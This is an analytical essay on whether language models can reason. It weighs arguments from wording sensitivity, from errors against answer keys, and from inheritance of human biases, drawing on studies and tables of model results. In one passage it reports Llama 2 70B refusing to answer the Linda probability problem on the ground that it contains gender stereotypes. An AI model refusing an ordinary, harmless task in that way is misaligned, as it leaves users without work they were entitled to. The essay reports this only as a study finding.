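A low test score does not by itself show that a model can't reason. Researchers mostly rely on three arguments to support that conclusion. The first is based on how irrelevant wording affects models' answers, the second on the errors themselves, and the third on the human text that models learn from.

### The argument from wording

1. Someone who applies a rule of logic or probability gives the same answer when the wording changes but the problem does not.
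2. Language models often change their answers in such cases.
3. Therefore, language models do not apply the rule. They match the wording to patterns in their training text.

The evidence for the second premise includes the token-bias experiments and Jev's opposite answers to two conjunction problems with the same structure. Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss a more cautious version of the argument. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor should begin to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the questions. Similarly, a model's failure on a reworded problem makes it less likely that its earlier success came from a general ability.

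A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a reasoning ability if a model with that ability would often fail too. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model can apply the conjunction rule, and that a model without this ability would fail a certain reworded problem 80% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or 6%. If the tempting wording would make even a model with the ability fail 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%.

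#### People respond to wording too

People often fail to use abilities they have. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, discuss a famous example, the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but many people choose the 3 instead of the 7.

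When the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. People with a mathematical education tend to do better on the abstract version, but in one study even academic mathematicians solved it less than half the time.

The first premise implies that those mathematicians do not reason. Lampinen and colleagues instead connect such results to an old debate about whether human thought works by manipulating abstract symbols or comes from learned associations. In either case, failing a standard that hardly any person meets does not show that models don't reason.

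In their easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the logical answer is absurd. Both usually chose the logical answer, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy, which suggests that both can set content aside. Content mattered much more for syllogisms and the Wason task, which are harder.

Comparing models with people is a good defence of the models only where both fail in the same way. The large models generally did better than people on the Wason task and made different mistakes. People did much better than models on the altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used.

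Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar riddle, in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. They compare this to people's failure to notice that Moses did not build the Ark, but admit that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle, which makes the parallel weak.

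#### Pattern matching in people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, accept that sensitivity to wording is a sign of pattern matching, but argue that people match patterns too. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. It is still north of Ali, because turning around changes only the direction Ali faces. On problems like this, people were right 58% of the time with nearby things such as paintings, and 64% with distant ones such as cities.

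Across all scenarios, people averaged 71%, and Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61%. Problem types that were hard for people were usually hard for Gemma too (a correlation of 0.89). Carelessness doesn't explain all the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the attention heads responsible. They changed either the relation that determines the answer ("north" to "south", for example) or a detail that shouldn't matter ("painting" to "mountain"), and measured which heads carried the effect of each change. Disabling the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Disabling the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than disabling heads at random.

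One study concludes that models resemble people because both match patterns. Disabling the models' detail-sensitive attention heads reduced the resemblance, but it also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance may reflect damage to the model. For people, the conclusion rests on similar behaviour alone, because researchers can't run the same test on human participants.

The conclusion also may not apply to the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above people, and their answers were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the best models have learned better patterns rather than more abstract rules, but they did not examine the heads of those models.

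"Pattern" and "rule" may not be opposites. A pattern that fits every argument of the form "all A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C" works as well as a rule for such arguments. It is more useful to ask how far a model's method extends, which a single reworded problem can't show. Grzankowski and colleagues note that no one has settled how much a new problem must differ from those in the training data before solving it counts as evidence of a general ability. Changing the characters' names is surely too little. But people also learn from examples, so a test that ruled out all help from earlier problems would be unfair to people as well as models.

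#### Having an ability and using it

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as knowing the rules of a grammar, from performance, such as what someone actually says. A tired speaker who makes a grammatical mistake still knows the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues apply this distinction to a well-known failure of language models, miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so its mistake is more like a problem with its input than with its counting.

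This distinction could excuse any failure if its defenders never had to say what prevented the model from succeeding. When they do name an obstacle, researchers can remove it and see whether the model then succeeds. GPT-4o largely ignored the base rate in the problem about Jason when Li and Rui asked it to "indicate" a probability, but used it when they asked it to "compute" one. It evidently had the ability but did not use it under the first wording. In the problem about Adam, the model did not produce sensible base rates even when explicitly instructed to apply Bayes' rule, so it may have lacked something the task required.

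If a model has an ability but doesn't use it, someone relying on its answer is no better off than if the model lacked the ability. But the remedy differs, because a better prompt can bring out an existing ability, while making up for a missing one requires more training or another tool.

### The argument from error

1. A test question has a right answer, which anyone with a certain ability would give when trying to answer correctly.
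2. A model gives a different answer.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the ability.

This argument does not depend on comparing different wordings of a question, but it assumes that the answer key is right, that the question has only one reasonable meaning, and that the model's output is an attempt at the correct answer.

The first assumption, that the answer key is correct, is sometimes false. For example, Li and Rui's answer key ignored a second witness's evidence, and almost half of the apparent errors that Kartáč and colleagues checked were mistakes in the key. These mistakes are easy to correct because the right answers can be calculated or proved.

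In a short comment article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that the same bias can be an error in one situation and a useful adaptation in another, so anyone who wants to correct it must first choose a norm. For example, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally good. But a doctor may choose the positive description because the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to that choice is using real information.

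This objection is persuasive for preferences and many estimates, but it has little force against the conjunction rule or the validity of a syllogism. These don't depend on anyone's circumstances or values, and we can prove the answer once we agree on what the question means.

#### What the question means

One of Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios shows how hard it can be to agree on what a question means. Coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The keyed answer is "colder", which 79% of people chose, but fewer than 1% chose it when the researchers replaced the coffee with stew.

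Studdiford and Lupyan treat this as an effect of irrelevant content. But when over 99% of people give the same supposedly wrong answer, they have probably understood the question differently. People rarely mention that someone turned on a stove near a stew unless the stew is going to be heated, whereas a cup of coffee usually stays where it is. If people read the question this way, the changed word was relevant, which also weakens the argument from wording.

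Similar doubts apply to "probable" in the Linda problem and to prompts that use "incorrect" to mean "invalid". A model that has learned ordinary English may give a reasonable answer to a question the experimenter did not mean to ask.

#### Prompts that ask for a quick answer

Some tests call for quick answers. Imannezhad and colleagues told GPT-5 to give its first impressions, and Ozeki and colleagues limited each of GPT-4's replies to ten tokens. Mistakes under these conditions matter because many people use models for quick answers, but the mistakes do not show that a model would fail with more time and clearer instructions.

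#### Models that were never trained to be correct

*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) challenges the assumption that a model's output is an attempt at a correct answer. A base model is trained only to predict how a text continues. The paper compares testing such a model's reasoning to testing a tumour classifier on how well it identifies patients' sex. If the classifier did worse on older patients, we could not conclude that a program trained to identify sex would have the same bias.

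Good training text doesn't solve the problem, because it includes wrong answers too. A textbook may present a wrong solution and then explain the mistake. A base model could continue a multiple-choice question the same way, with "C" followed by an explanation of why C is wrong. Automatic scoring often reads only the "C" and counts it as the model's answer.

Chan and colleagues illustrate their argument with two kinds of prompt:

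- Valid: If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
- Invalid: If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

"If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch" together imply that Sam made dinner. But the first premise and "Sam made dinner" do not imply that Ann had lunch, because Sam might have made dinner anyway.

A model could complete both prompts without using logic by combining two mechanisms that researchers have found in language models. One selects the name that has appeared only once, and the other repeats the words that followed that name earlier. Together they produce the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner" for the first prompt and the invalid conclusion "Ann had lunch" for the second.

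Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most models completed most prompts of both kinds in the predicted way. Some, such as Gemma 3 1B, did so less often on the invalid prompts, but this wasn't because they had detected the fallacy. They tended to draw other irrelevant or invalid conclusions or mix up details, as in "Ann had dinner".

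This is good evidence that a base model can produce a correct completion without using logic. It is weaker evidence that the training goal is responsible, because the 13 models include no instruction-tuned ones for comparison. The prompts also end with "Therefore", which encourages the models to state a conclusion even when nothing interesting follows.

#### Objections to the argument about base models

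Chan and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that developers now mix worked solutions and instructions into the training text for base models, so the boundary between the types of model is unclear. They answer that this text still includes bad reasoning. The second is that the right prompts can make a base model follow instructions. They agree, but say researchers then have to show that the model is following them. The third is that a base model's scores often predict how well it will perform after further training. They accept that this is useful to developers, but point out that a later improvement may come from following instructions better as well as from reasoning better.

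Some researchers think it is fair to judge instruction-tuned models by correctness, because the sample replies used in training are meant to be successful. This is mostly right, though human raters also reward answers that merely seem right.

If Chan and colleagues are right, the argument from error fails for base models. Lampinen and colleagues did find belief bias in the outputs of Chinchilla and PaLM 2, but we shouldn't assume that it comes from failed attempts at logic. We also can't assume that later models handle syllogisms with the circuit found in GPT-2 Medium. The argument is unaffected for instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models, which most of the recent studies tested.

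### The argument from inheritance

1. Human writing contains the typical errors of human judgment.
2. Models learn to reproduce the patterns in human writing, and human raters then reward answers that seem right to them.
3. Therefore, models make the errors that people make.

The argument would explain the errors even if models can reason. If it is right, a model's wrong answers will tend to be the ones people give. This won't hold for every error, because some have other causes. Song and colleagues point out that models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the order of information can matter whatever the training text contains.

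#### Whether the wrong answers are human ones

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested the prediction in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024). They gave seven models twelve classic problems, ten times each, at default settings. They classified a wrong answer as human-like if it matched the bias psychologists had documented for that problem.

| Published June 2024 | Wrong answers (of 120) | Human-like wrong answers | No answer |
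|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 41 | 15 | 1 |
| Bard | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 46 | 0 | 50 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers, or 19%, were human-like (counts calculated from the published percentages). The rest included arithmetic mistakes, false statements and sound reasoning followed by the wrong final answer. Llama 2 70B often refused to answer, and objected to the Linda problem because it contained "harmful gender stereotypes". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the models are irrational in a different way from people, partly because the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

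The totals don't show how widely the results differed between problems. On the Linda problem, the conjunction fallacy accounted for at least six of GPT-3.5's nine failures, seven of Claude 2's eight and six of Llama 2 7B's eight. These are minimums because the study's results for each problem combine human-like mistakes with correct, well-reasoned answers. The Linda problem alone therefore accounts for more than a quarter of all the human-like errors.

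The opposite happened on a problem about AIDS that tests for the inverse fallacy, the confusion that may lead people to answer 80% in the screening problem. None of the 30 replies from the Llama 2 models to the original version was correct or human-like. Of GPT-3.5's ten replies, one was correct and at most one was human-like. This problem requires a calculation, so a weak model can make many other errors before it can make the human one. The prediction of human-like errors held for the conjunction fallacy in several of these models, but not for the inverse fallacy, which is related to base-rate neglect.

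Another finding counts against a close match between the models and people. Four of the problems came in a second version that people find easier. For the models, the second version was easier only in the AIDS problem, and even there not for Llama 2. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had seen the original versions in training.

#### Stronger models and human-like errors

The results from Richardson and colleagues seem to point the other way. Among the 38 models they tested, a larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers were fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. They found the same trend when they measured strength by estimated training compute (a correlation of 0.49 across the 19 models with estimates) and by scores on a set of general benchmarks (nine models).

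The two studies are more compatible than they look. In the table above, 29% of the wrong answers from GPT-4, Claude 2, Bard and GPT-3.5 were human-like, against 11% for the three Llama 2 models, which had lower accuracy. Human-like errors may require some ability, because a model has to understand a problem before it can make the mistake that people tend to make. The studies also used different kinds of problems. Richardson and colleagues kept only problems for which the theory predicts a specific fallacy, while Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included several that require arithmetic.

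Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may learn from more examples of faulty human reasoning, or that training on human feedback may make models reason more alike. Both explanations fit the argument from inheritance, but Richardson and colleagues tested neither and say their results don't support any particular cause. A study by Itzhak and colleagues, cited by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, gives more direct evidence about training. It found that instruction tuning and human feedback can strengthen biases or create new ones. The study covered three biases, including belief bias.

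#### Why copying does not explain enough

The idea that models inherit errors from human text is less able to explain why those errors disappear. Human text still contains the conjunction fallacy, yet GPT-4 and its successors usually answer the original Linda problem correctly. A defender can reply that the text also contains the solution, which a model may copy instead. But then the argument is consistent with either answer, and we can't use it to predict which one a model will give unless we know which is more common in the training text.

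Some people extend the argument to correct answers, saying that if a model only predicts the next word from human-written text, there is no need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if prediction and reasoning are competing explanations and prediction is the better one.

Next-word prediction and reasoning may be compatible. A model has to complete a syllogism to predict the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so it could learn some logic by learning to predict text. Chan and colleagues' experiment shows that it could also learn a shortcut that gives the same word. The model predicts the next word in both cases, so we can't infer from this whether it will reject an invalid argument or solve a problem in new wording.

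### What AI-written proofs do and do not settle

Anyone who makes the general claim that language models can't reason now has to explain the models' results in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been an open question since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones.

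The models can't have recalled the proof, because nobody had found one. A believable conclusion couldn't have made up for an invalid step either, because Lean checks only whether the steps are valid. Someone who thinks that models only match patterns could attribute the proof mostly to a search through many attempts, with a checker rejecting the bad ones, though such a search would still need a model that proposes good enough steps. The much narrower claim that certain models fail to reason on certain tasks is more defensible.

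A model's ability to write proofs does not establish how it will answer a quick question about Linda, since the mathematicians who failed the Wason task could also prove theorems. The person asking may be using a smaller model with its thinking phase off, and usually has no program to check the reply. A story about a bank teller also doesn't make it obvious, as a request for a proof does, that every step must follow.

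### Observations that would separate the accounts

Each argument suggests a different explanation for a model's errors. The model may lack the reasoning ability, it may be answering a familiar problem with similar wording, or it may have learned the error from people. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | The ability is missing | Familiar wording determines the answer | The error comes from people |
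|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem in many new wordings | wrong in nearly all | right when the wording resembles a solved problem | wrong where people are usually wrong |
| An altered puzzle that people find easy | often wrong, with no typical answer | the answer to the famous version | usually right |
| More time, or an instruction to calculate | still wrong | often right | no clear prediction |
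| Training text without this human error | still wrong | little change if the solved problems remain | the error becomes rare |

The answer o1 gave to the altered Linda problem is a good example of the second test. The model explained its answer by discussing the original problem, and its mistake was neither random nor typical of humans, as the pattern-matching account predicts.

More than one account can be true of the same model. GPT-4o made the typical human mistake on disguised conjunction problems, which fits the third account. But it almost stopped making that mistake after three worked examples, so it had the ability to avoid it.

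The last test in the table would be the most direct, but it requires control over the training text. Researchers could train two small models on texts that differ only in whether they include passages where people commit the conjunction fallacy, then compare the models' errors on new problems. To avoid Chan and colleagues' objection, they would have to give both models the same instruction tuning before the test. Researchers can find such passages at least when the training data is public. Chan and colleagues found deliberate examples of faulty reasoning in the training text of the open model OLMo 2, including a wrong solution to a Bayesian inference problem.
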